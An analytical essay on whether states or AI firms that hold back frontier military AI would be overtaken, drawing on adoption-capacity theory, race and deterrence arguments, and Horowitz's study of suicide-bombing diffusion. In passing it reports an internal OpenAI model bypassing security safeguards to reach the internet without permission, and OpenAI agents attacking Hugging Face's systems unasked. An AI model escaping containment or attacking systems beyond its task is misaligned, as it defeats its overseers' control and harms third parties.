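# Which States and Firms Can Absorb Frontier Military AI, and Whether Holding Back Means Being Overtaken

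## What the claim about restraint says, and what would make it true

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting drone video to steering weapons. Private companies write much of the underlying software. The most capable general models at any given date, known as frontier AI, come from the few firms that can afford to train them, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When someone proposes that a government or firm hold back from building or using such systems, a common reply is that a rival will not hold back and will overtake whoever does.

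The claim is usually worded "if we do not build it, they will". Donald Trump gave a short version in September 2026, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. He told journalists that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. People who want the slowdown share part of this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian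 powers".

Firms also make the argument about one another. Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to the research institute GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning, reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

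*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials unwilling to fall behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI altogether. A government that wrongly believes holding back means being overtaken would take that risk needlessly, but wrongly rejecting the claim could leave it militarily weaker than its rivals.

The sentence doesn't specify who "they" are or what "it" is. Trump and Johnson mean China by "they", while Anthropic's policy is about other AI developers, several of them in the same country. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI passes it, Anthropic loses customers, but the American military can buy from OpenAI instead. As for "it", Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities leading in AI consists of, how large the lead must be, how long it must last, and how a small advantage on a frontier model turns into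 military domination. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the rest of the case "more asserted than demonstrated".

### Four kinds of restraint

Holding back can mean several different acts, and a rival gains something different from each.

A firm may decline to train or release a stronger model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start pre-training, the long first stage of training, on its next model until January at the earliest. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.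 Both companies admit that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and the delays give their rivals time.

A firm may build the model and refuse to let armed forces use it. In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz named DeepMind, which Google owns, as a company that actively rejected military work. Such a refusal removes one supplier but doesn't make the technology unavailable. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have since accepted Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind as an extension of American state power, even though it had rejected military work.

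A state may decline to field AI in a given role, for example by forbidding software from choosing and attacking targets without a person's approval. International promises so far fall well short of that. At the third summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 countries endorsed the closing document, compared with about sixty at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe these documents as unenforceable and their typical content as common sense, such as using AI in line with the laws of war. A country can endorse them without giving anything up. If a country did rule out a role, its firms could still train models and its forces could still use AI everywhere else, so a rival would gain only in that role.

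Finally, a state may limit frontier development at home. Amodei asks for a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace development. The claim about restraint is strongest here, because when a country stops all its firms, no domestic rival can take their place and only foreign firms keep advancing.

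A state or firm may do any of these things unilaterally, without a promise that rivals will do the same, or as part of a bargain. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but limits on the pace of progress wait for agreement among firms in democracies, and then for talks between democratic and authoritarian governments. "They will build it anyway" is an objection to unilateral restraint. Against a bargain, the objection has to be that the other side will cheat, and its strength depends on how well each side can check on the other.

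Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a promise by the United States not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made that possible. A government could make such a promise and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### Technology, fielded capability and military innovation

Much of the confusion about being overtaken comes from treating a model, a weapon in service and a new way of fighting as one thing. A technology is a tool that works. It becomes a fielded capability when trained units have it, can keep it running and have permission to use it. Horowitz defines a military innovation as a significant change in how a military behaves and fights, meant to make it better at turning its capabilities into power. Armies fielded tanks in the First World War, for example, but the innovation came a generation later, when the German army combined tanks with its other arms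 in the method now called blitzkrieg.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or innovation from its first user to others. To absorb a technology is to turn it into a working military capability at scale, which takes more than buying or testing it. When a news story reports that an army "has" AI, the writer may mean that the army has bought it, tested it or absorbed it. Horowitz judged in 2018 that no military had yet used AI in a way that counted as an innovation. By the time of the A Coruña summit, he and Kahn could point to new AI tools on the battlefields of Ukraine and Gaza, so AI is now a fielded capability in some places. It is harder to say whether any military has turned it into an innovation.

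### What armed forces use AI for

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning it has many uses and needs many further inventions before it brings benefits. Its current military uses fall into four groups.

The oldest use is intelligence analysis. Project Maven, an American programme, began as an effort to analyse drone video with algorithms. Instead of watching hours of empty road, an analyst can watch only the minutes in which a truck appears. Language models do similar work on text, such as condensing a day's foreign-language reports into a page.

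Decision support and targeting come next in the chain. Software combines reports from many sensors and proposes a list of targets, perhaps with a weapon for each, and an officer accepts or rejects the proposals. Maven has since grown into this kind of targeting system.

In cyber operations, models look for flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A military unit might use one to get into an air-defence network before a raid. The best-known demonstration came during a non-military test in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets.

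The last group is software that guides uncrewed weapons. When jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, a small image-recognition program on board can keep the target in view and steer the drone over the final stretch. Such programs help make possible what Horowitz calls precise mass, the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. They are far from frontier AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, class late-phase targeting as a narrow application, separate from general systems that can plan and reason, though they add that the boundary is blurring. A firm that postpones its next frontier model does nothing to slow the development of these drones, but it may do a good deal to slow the next generation of cyber tools.

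### Five conditions for being overtaken

For a rival to overtake a restrainer, five things have to be true:

1. The rival wants the capability that the restrainer has given up.
2. It can pay for that capability or copy it.
3. It can reorganize its forces to use it.
4. Using it brings a real military advantage.
5. The advantage lasts long enough to matter.

If any one of these conditions fails, the restrainer is not overtaken, though it may still lose part of its lead. All five would hold together only about a third of the time if, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice they are linked, because a government that badly wants something will spend more on it and push its generals harder, so the true figure would probably be higher.

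The condition that a rival wants the capability is easily met for drones and intelligence software, but less obviously for the most ambitious systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if China is not planning to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) quickly, the United States has no urgent need to race. What a rival wants also depends on what it thinks the other side is doing. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes regard both the American call to slow down and the American refusal as ways to contain China, and people who see restraint that way are unlikely to return it.

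Most of the cost of a frontier model is compute, the specialized chips and data centres that train and run it. Rivals without enough compute have cheaper options. They can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, or they can use distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both suit a fast follower, a state or firm that lets others go first and copies them soon afterwards. But distillation can only close a gap. It can't by itself put the copier ahead, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, so a rival that depends on it would lose its source of improvement if the leader stopped.

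A military must also be able to reorganize to use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut", and the other experts they interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that how fast and how far an innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires (its financial intensity) and how much organizational change it requires. He calls an organization's ability to make such changes its organizational capital. The same condition applies to the side that holds back, since a military that could not have absorbed a stronger model loses little for now by going without one.

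Whether the capability brings an advantage depends partly on who else has it. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it but helped produce the stalemate of the trenches when both sides had it along with barbed wire. Those who talk of an AI race often mean a race for something much bigger, a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide this, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from an enemy's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to below a disastrous level. *Against racing to AGI* argues that losing the race is far less frightening without such an advantage to win, and that it is not clear "race" is the right word, since a race has a finishing line and competition over GDP,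 for example, is not called a race.

A first-mover advantage is the lead an innovator holds until others match or counter it. Horowitz thought that military AI would spread quickly and leads would be short if it stayed close to commercial AI, but that leads would be longer if the important uses came out of defence research or needed computing power that only the richest could buy. For frontier models, Amodei gives rough numbers in the Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. His own company's delay is at least six weeks. A six-week delay gives away half the lead over an American competitor three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter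 of the lead over a Chinese developer. The second figure fits the view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But if Chinese developers kept up their pace, four to eight delays of that length would use up the whole lead.

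## The case for the claim: rivals will not wait

People who believe the claim expect China to keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and they doubt that anyone could verify that a promise to stop was being kept. Some also believe that future AI will be so powerful that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world.

The American government officially regards military AI as a race. In a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the memorandum, the newest commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth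 also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend, but he gave no estimate of either risk.

The memorandum builds on Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179, which makes American dominance in AI a policy goal, and on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". A commission that advises Congress on China had already gone further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Company leaders use similar language. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

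Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google and has since founded companies that build drones for Ukraine's defence, gives a more military reason for hurrying. In an interview with Gardels, *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, he argued that militaries should now be compared by the whole system that lets them see, decide, strike and update themselves faster than their enemies, rather than by their drones or missiles. On that view, a country that skips a generation of AI slows down everything its forces do.

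Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, gives the fullest argument that rivals would not agree to wait. A pause or treaty works only if everyone complies, but states can hide or falsify software and training data. Inspectors who examined a country's AI systems would also learn how to penetrate them, so no major power would let inspectors in. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, because Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several companies have similar ambitions. Ferguson discloses investments in the chip maker Nvidia and in six AI venture funds.

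His point about concealment is stronger for drone software than for frontier models. A frontier model needs a very large stock of chips, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares to uranium, a material governments learned to track. Schmidt wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

### Why each side assumes the worst

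In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safe make its rivals feel less safe, so they respond in kind. AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders find progress hard to see. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* contrasts it with an aircraft carrier, whose construction a rival can watch. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show how good the model inside is. Even the model's owner may be unsure, since tests of AI are imprecise. Cautious planners therefore assume that a rival is further along than it seems. A promise to pause does little to calm them, because it is hard to tell from outside whether the rival is keeping it.

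Horowitz expected this pressure whether military AI spread slowly or quickly. Suppose copying a rival's battle-management software takes five years because it depends on classified data and special hardware. The first country to have it can fight for five years with software its enemy lacks, and if small differences matter in battle, no country wants to get it late. Now suppose copying takes six months. Being first is worth much less, but every country that wants the software will soon have it, so one that abstains falls behind all of them. States then race just to keep up, and they may also start competing in numbers because their systems will be about equally good.

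This explains why governments will feel pressed to race, but it does not show that a state that holds back will be overtaken. If copying takes six months, a state that has paused can change its mind and catch up in that time, provided it has kept its engineers and chips and no war breaks out in the meantime. A leader that pauses when copying takes five years keeps what it has already fielded, and its rival can get past it only by inventing something better.

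*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the case for racing more formal by comparing it with a nuclear standoff. A government that strikes first wins a prize V with probability π, the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If the strike fails, the government suffers the damage D of a nuclear war, and it pays a fixed cost I either way. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

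V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 102. It rises to 1,002 if the damage (D) rises to 1,000, or to 910 if the chance of success (π) falls to 0.1 instead. In this case the prospect of disaster holds both sides back. In the paper's AI race, each side goes ahead, because whoever waits faces the same chance of catastrophe from the rival's AI and also loses the prize.

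The result depends on assuming that one side's waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If a pause led the other side to slow down too, or if racing made developers careless about safety, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts, waiting would reduce the danger somewhat and the comparison with the nuclear standoff would look less bleak.

### When a lead of months would be enough

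The strongest believers think that AI will soon do AI research itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead could then grow. The first developer to automate research would get better models, which would do research faster still, and the gap would widen until it became an economic and then a military advantage. If research sped up tenfold, a developer six months ahead could make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the same starting point. A six-week delay then would give up more than a year's worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear weapons.

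Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents as well. AI might make this possible by revealing hidden submarines, finding every mobile missile launcher, or making missile defence work. They think superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, could speed up all later military innovation, and they compare a state that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large enough lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation.

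Submarines show why the pace matters. The first American Columbia-class missile submarine was begun in 2020 and is due to be finished in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve boats had first deployed, sensors would be fifty years ahead of those the navy had expected to face when it retired the class.

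### Whether AI could do the absorbing

Adoption-capacity theory holds that an armed force's ability to reorganize limits what it can do with a new technology. On the strong version of the race argument, a sufficiently capable AI could ease that limit because, unlike any earlier invention, it could help with its own adoption. It could design weapons that suited a country's existing factories, write the software that connects old radars to new missiles, and plan the retraining and the budgets. A state with little organizational capital could then use AI to make up for some of what it lacked. A state that had given up the best models would not have that help.

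Hegseth is already funding experiments of this kind. Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the Department of War strategy, is to develop AI agents that assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".

Some evidence from small drones suggests that AI can lower the barrier. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, says Ukrainian drone operators told him that members of an elite unit hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time, while an average pilot manages 15–20%. When software steers the last few hundred metres, they said, the rate exceeds 80% after about half an hour's training. An army that can't spare months to train pilots gains a lot from that.

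But the software replaced one skill of one soldier. It didn't require anybody to give up a command, a budget or a career path, which are the changes that armed forces resist. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The Navy passed over an armed successor and bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets. An AI good at designing aircraft would not have helped, because the Navy already had the design. Faster invention may even widen the gap between what laboratories produce and what forces can use, and Pruet and colleagues concede that no institution has the structures or experience to cope with a century of military science every decade. The argument seems to depend on an AI that can also persuade or bypass the people who object, and nobody has shown that one could do that inside an armed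 force.

### Replies to the decisive lead

On ChinaTalk, Horowitz said the idea that China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first rests on three assumptions. AGI would have to be a finish line, with a sudden jump in capability for the country that crossed it. Coming second would have to be worthless because the winner's new powers would cancel out everything others had. The attacker would also have to see the advance clearly enough to know what to hit and when. Horowitz doubts all three. People have tended to stop calling something AI once machines can do it, so he thinks they could still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI has arrived. A government with even a little doubt that it had lost for good would probably try to catch up before starting a war with a nuclear power.

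The case for racing depends on there being a finish line and on second place being worthless, but not on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Such visibility even conflicts with the case, since the security dilemma is so sharp because nobody can see how far the rival has got. A government that can't see this also can't time an attack well.

*Against racing to AGI* argues against the idea that second place is worthless by ranking AI in levels of capability. AI at level 10 might well give its owner a decisive advantage over a country at level 1, but not necessarily over one at level 9, which is where the rival would be in a close race. Believers in an intelligence explosion can answer that the gap wouldn't stay at one level for long, which brings the dispute back to whether leads grow or shrink once AI does the research.

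Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to gaining a decisive lead. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that nuclear deterrence limits how far even a technologically superior state can impose its will. According to the summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they consider even a 95% effective first strike too dangerous to try, since an enemy with 600 warheads would still have 30. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the weapons aren't on a hackable network, that seawater distorts submarine engine noise however good the listener is, and that states would harden their arsenals if they saw the threat coming. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. Hardening also takes time, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* questions whether forces that take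 decades to modify could keep up with much faster science.

Patell and Guest cite a manuscript by a scholar named Coates, who concludes that technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI. They listed the manuscript as forthcoming in February 2026, so readers could not check its reasoning. For now, the published arguments about retaliation carry more weight.

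Patell and Guest's own model deals with the danger of being ahead. A rival that fears conquest can attack early and lose c, or trust the leader and lose V if the leader turns aggressive, which happens with probability p. It holds off only if p is no greater than c/V. If conquest would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks when the chance of aggression is above 10%. If the leader has nuclear weapons, a preventive war might be almost as bad as conquest, and the rival would attack only if it were nearly certain of aggression. Patell and Guest point out that real governments are also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States is on course for one, so it would take less to reassure them.

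Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a lead could be decisive but advise against an all-out race. They think voluntary pauses by industry can't change the competition, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a state that holds back can avoid being overtaken by sabotaging its rival's project. Horowitz thinks such attacks are harder than people assume, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival's moves, much as hardened nuclear forces stabilised the Cold War.

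### How the answer depends on the future

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and the law student Tal Feldman tried to sort out these disagreements in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether catching up will be easy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and restraint has different disadvantages for the United States in each.

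| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What holding back would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Most dangerous; only a mutual deal makes sense, and it would be fragile |
| Yes | Hard | No | The United States could afford to restrain itself alone |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | A short but real period of vulnerability, so race defensively |
| Yes | Easy | No | More attractive, but China might race in secret |
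| No | Hard | Yes | Falling behind in a slow contest with lower stakes |
| No | Hard | No | Little danger; room to work on safety |
| No | Easy | Yes | Some military and intelligence risk; spreading AI matters more than leading |
| No | Easy | No | A weak security case for heavy public spending |

Holding back is dangerous mostly in scenarios where China races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which would put the world in one of the milder scenarios. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached it first, so an American sprint might provoke the race it was meant to win.

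They want intelligence agencies to watch the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate it, and what China invests in. The clearest sign that the strong version of the argument is right would be a growing lead, with one developer going from six months ahead to two years ahead while its rivals were still spending heavily. Another would be a military breakthrough that arrived decades early and that the other side failed to counter, such as reliable tracking of submerged submarines. The evidence on absorption would be an armed force with a poor record of reform using AI to plan and carry out a real reorganization within a year or two. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day deadline wouldn't count, because it covers only delivery.

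Events so far count against the idea that a lead of months in present AI is decisive. If American models are months ahead of Chinese ones, they must be much further ahead of anything Iran has. Yet Ferguson, who believes in the AI race, judges that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran because its forces had too few AI-enabled drones and too many expensive crewed weapons. A believer in the strong version of the claim can reply that today's AI cannot run AI research by itself, and that the value of a lead will change when it can.

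## The case against: few rivals can absorb a major innovation

A rival can acquire a technology without being able to fight with it, though believers in the race mostly assume otherwise. Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was the first to develop shell guns and the first to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship, yet it did not overtake the British. According to Larsen's *Power and Arms* (2018), the French could not agree on how to use these inventions and never worked them into their naval strategy. Larsen takes the example from Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which set out adoption-capacity theory.

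Many scholars had expected copying to be quick. Kenneth Waltz, who saw international politics as competition among states with no authority above them, initially suggested that states would soon imitate whatever military technology worked for others. Larsen explains this expectation by noting that states are under pressure to match their competitors and can save money by using research that others have paid for. If copying is that quick, rivals will soon have any weapon that one state gives up.

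In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to send large forces to war quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same, as Waltz would expect. The disagreement is over how long copying takes and how many states manage it.

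### What an innovation demands

Each major military innovation has what Horowitz calls a demonstration point, when other governments can first see roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons that was Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. After that, money and organization limit who can adopt the innovation.

Horowitz judges an innovation's financial intensity mainly by the cost of each unit, but also by whether the technology has civilian uses. If it does, companies pay for much of the development and sell the results widely. Firms built railways to move freight, for example, and dense networks spread too fast for any army to keep a rail advantage for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market and have proved unusually hard to copy.

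Organizational capital is harder to observe. Horowitz calls it "a virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning the doctrine, education and training that let a force adjust when warfare changes. He looks for three signs of it.

Horowitz uses budgets to see how much a military spends on experiments. He judges from its internal documents how broadly it defines its critical task, the job it believes it exists to do. The US Army in Vietnam defined its task narrowly, as applying overwhelming firepower. That led to search-and-destroy missions and to counting bodies as a measure of success, and it made counterinsurgency harder to learn. The last sign is organizational age, which Horowitz counts from the latest change of regime or defeat in a major war, so a 200-year-old army that lost a major war five years ago counts as five years old. He borrowed the idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Long-settled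 organizations have more people who can veto a change, and more whose standing depends on the old methods. The Yale reviewer objects that an old organization may have lasted because it is good at adapting.

Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first adopter had. This estimate is rough, since a very flexible first adopter may have had far more than it needed. If an innovation requires money M and organizational capital K, another state with m and k can adopt it only if m ≥ M and k ≥ K, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other.

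Horowitz wants a state's capacity to absorb an innovation, k, measured before the innovation appears. Otherwise the theory would be circular, because capacity would be inferred from the success it is meant to explain. The Yale reviewer thinks this risk remains because Horowitz never defines organizational capital precisely.

### Why strong militaries get stuck

Part of the theory comes from research on business. Large firms tend to do well when an innovation improves something they already do. They often do badly when it calls for new tasks and routines, as Clayton Christensen found among disk drive makers and Rebecca Henderson found in the semiconductor industry. Their expertise blinds them to the new method, and their experts have reasons to resist it.

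The officers running an armed force may be the ones who stand to lose from an innovation. Fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which Horowitz describes as relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The US Navy's battleship admirals, known as the "gun club", lost their dominance when carriers became the Navy's main ships, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, found that a force has to change whom it promotes before a new way of fighting takes hold, so the officers who control promotions may have to put their own successors at a disadvantage.

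A military can adopt AI quickly for one purpose and stall on another, so its early speed is a poor guide to how it will do later. Horowitz thought Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten the status of any powerful group and left each service working much as before. Replacing a small number of crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be far harder.

### Four kinds of innovation

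Combining the two requirements gives four cases. The table follows the version Lin-Greenberg uses to teach the theory at MIT, in *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024).

| | Low financial intensity | High financial intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Little organizational change | Chemical warfare: spreads fast; small, brief effect on the balance of power; short lead | Nuclear weapons: medium speed; favours existing powers; fairly short lead |
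| Much organizational change | Suicide terrorism, blitzkrieg: medium speed; threatens existing powers; fairly long lead | Carrier warfare: spreads slowly; large, lasting effect on the balance of power; long lead |

Horowitz's book covers nuclear weapons, suicide terrorism, carriers and battleships at length. Battleships belong in the middle of the table because they made moderate financial and organizational demands.

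If an innovation is cheap and easy to adopt, almost anyone who wants it can get it, so nobody keeps a large advantage for long. A state that held back would soon face many rivals with the weapon, but it could also get the weapon quickly if it changed its mind.

When an innovation is expensive but easy to fit into existing forces, price is the only barrier to adopting it. Rich states can follow the pioneer fairly soon, which widens the gap between them and the poor states that can't afford it. A rich state that holds back on such an innovation has to worry about other rich states overtaking it.

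Cheap but disruptive innovations are the most difficult for a leading power. Any military can afford them, and those most likely to fail to adopt them are old, successful ones that have invested heavily in their current way of fighting. Smaller and newer forces can gain on them, so a leading military might fall behind even if it never chose restraint.

Few states can adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive. If a fifth of states have the money, a quarter have the flexibility, and the two are unrelated, only one state in twenty can adopt it. The pioneer's advantage lasts because so few can follow, and Horowitz expects the pioneer's gain in power to be proportional to how long it alone has the innovation.

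That last prediction makes the theory less reassuring for a state that holds back. Slow diffusion protects the state against most of its rivals, but if one of the few capable rivals goes ahead, the state may be behind for decades. The theory is therefore a good answer to American fears that everybody will have the weapon, but a much weaker answer to fears that China will.

The theory also does not rule out a late adopter overtaking the leader. Late adopters face lower barriers because they can learn from those who went first. A review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives the example of the dreadnought, the British battleship that outclassed every earlier one. Germany was inferior at first but then gained on Britain, partly because it had no large, out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon.

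### What states do instead of adopting

A state that can't or won't adopt an innovation can still counter it, ally with a state that has it, or become neutral and try to stay out of the contest. Most countries that worry about aircraft carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost less and need less reorganization. Many countries able to build nuclear weapons have instead allied with the United States, accepting obligations in return for its protection.

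These options make restraint less dangerous than "being overtaken" implies, though they help some states more than others. A middle power that gives up autonomous weapons can rely on an ally that has them. The United States has no stronger ally, and neutrality would mean giving up its alliances, so it would have to rely on countermeasures. A government planning restraint would need to know whether a cheap countermeasure exists. Jamming, for example, may be enough against remotely piloted drones but not against self-guiding ones.

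### The test on suicide terrorism

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), a companion article to the book, Horowitz tested the theory on suicide bombing, where money hardly matters. An often-cited estimate puts the cost of a bomb at $150. The organizational demands are much heavier, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, change how it trains them, and accept the loss of members and what they know. Unlike states, terrorist groups can't hide or become neutral, so Horowitz assumed that all of them had reason to consider the tactic. If the theory is right, young groups without settled methods should adopt it and old ones should not.

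He began with 823 groups from a database covering 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He then estimated how the probability of adoption, p, varied with organizational age, using a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting. With age as the only explanatory variable, b was −0.066, so ten more years multiplied the odds by e^(−0.66), or about 0.52. When Horowitz added controls for the groups' motives, regions and links to al-Qaeda, b was −0.048, and ten more years still cut the odds by nearly 40%.

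Almost all of this effect came from religious groups. By his estimate they had a 50–60% chance of adopting in their first five years, 27% at year fifteen and 15% at year twenty-two. Non-religious groups were unlikely to adopt at any age, and their age made no significant difference. Horowitz thinks religious networks passed on the know-how. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly members of Hamas, to Lebanon. There they apparently trained with Hezbollah, the group that had made the tactic famous. Al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

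In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case and concluded that, once they corrected the design, the evidence "fails to support adoption capacity theory". Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quoted and answered his replies in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

They objected first to how he measured age. He subtracted the year a group began from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and broke up a year later counted as 23 years old, and one that formed in 2005 counted as one, though neither had had time to develop a bureaucracy. The variable recorded when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have adopted it because they were young and flexible, or because they formed when the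 tactic was famous and attracted people who wanted to use it.

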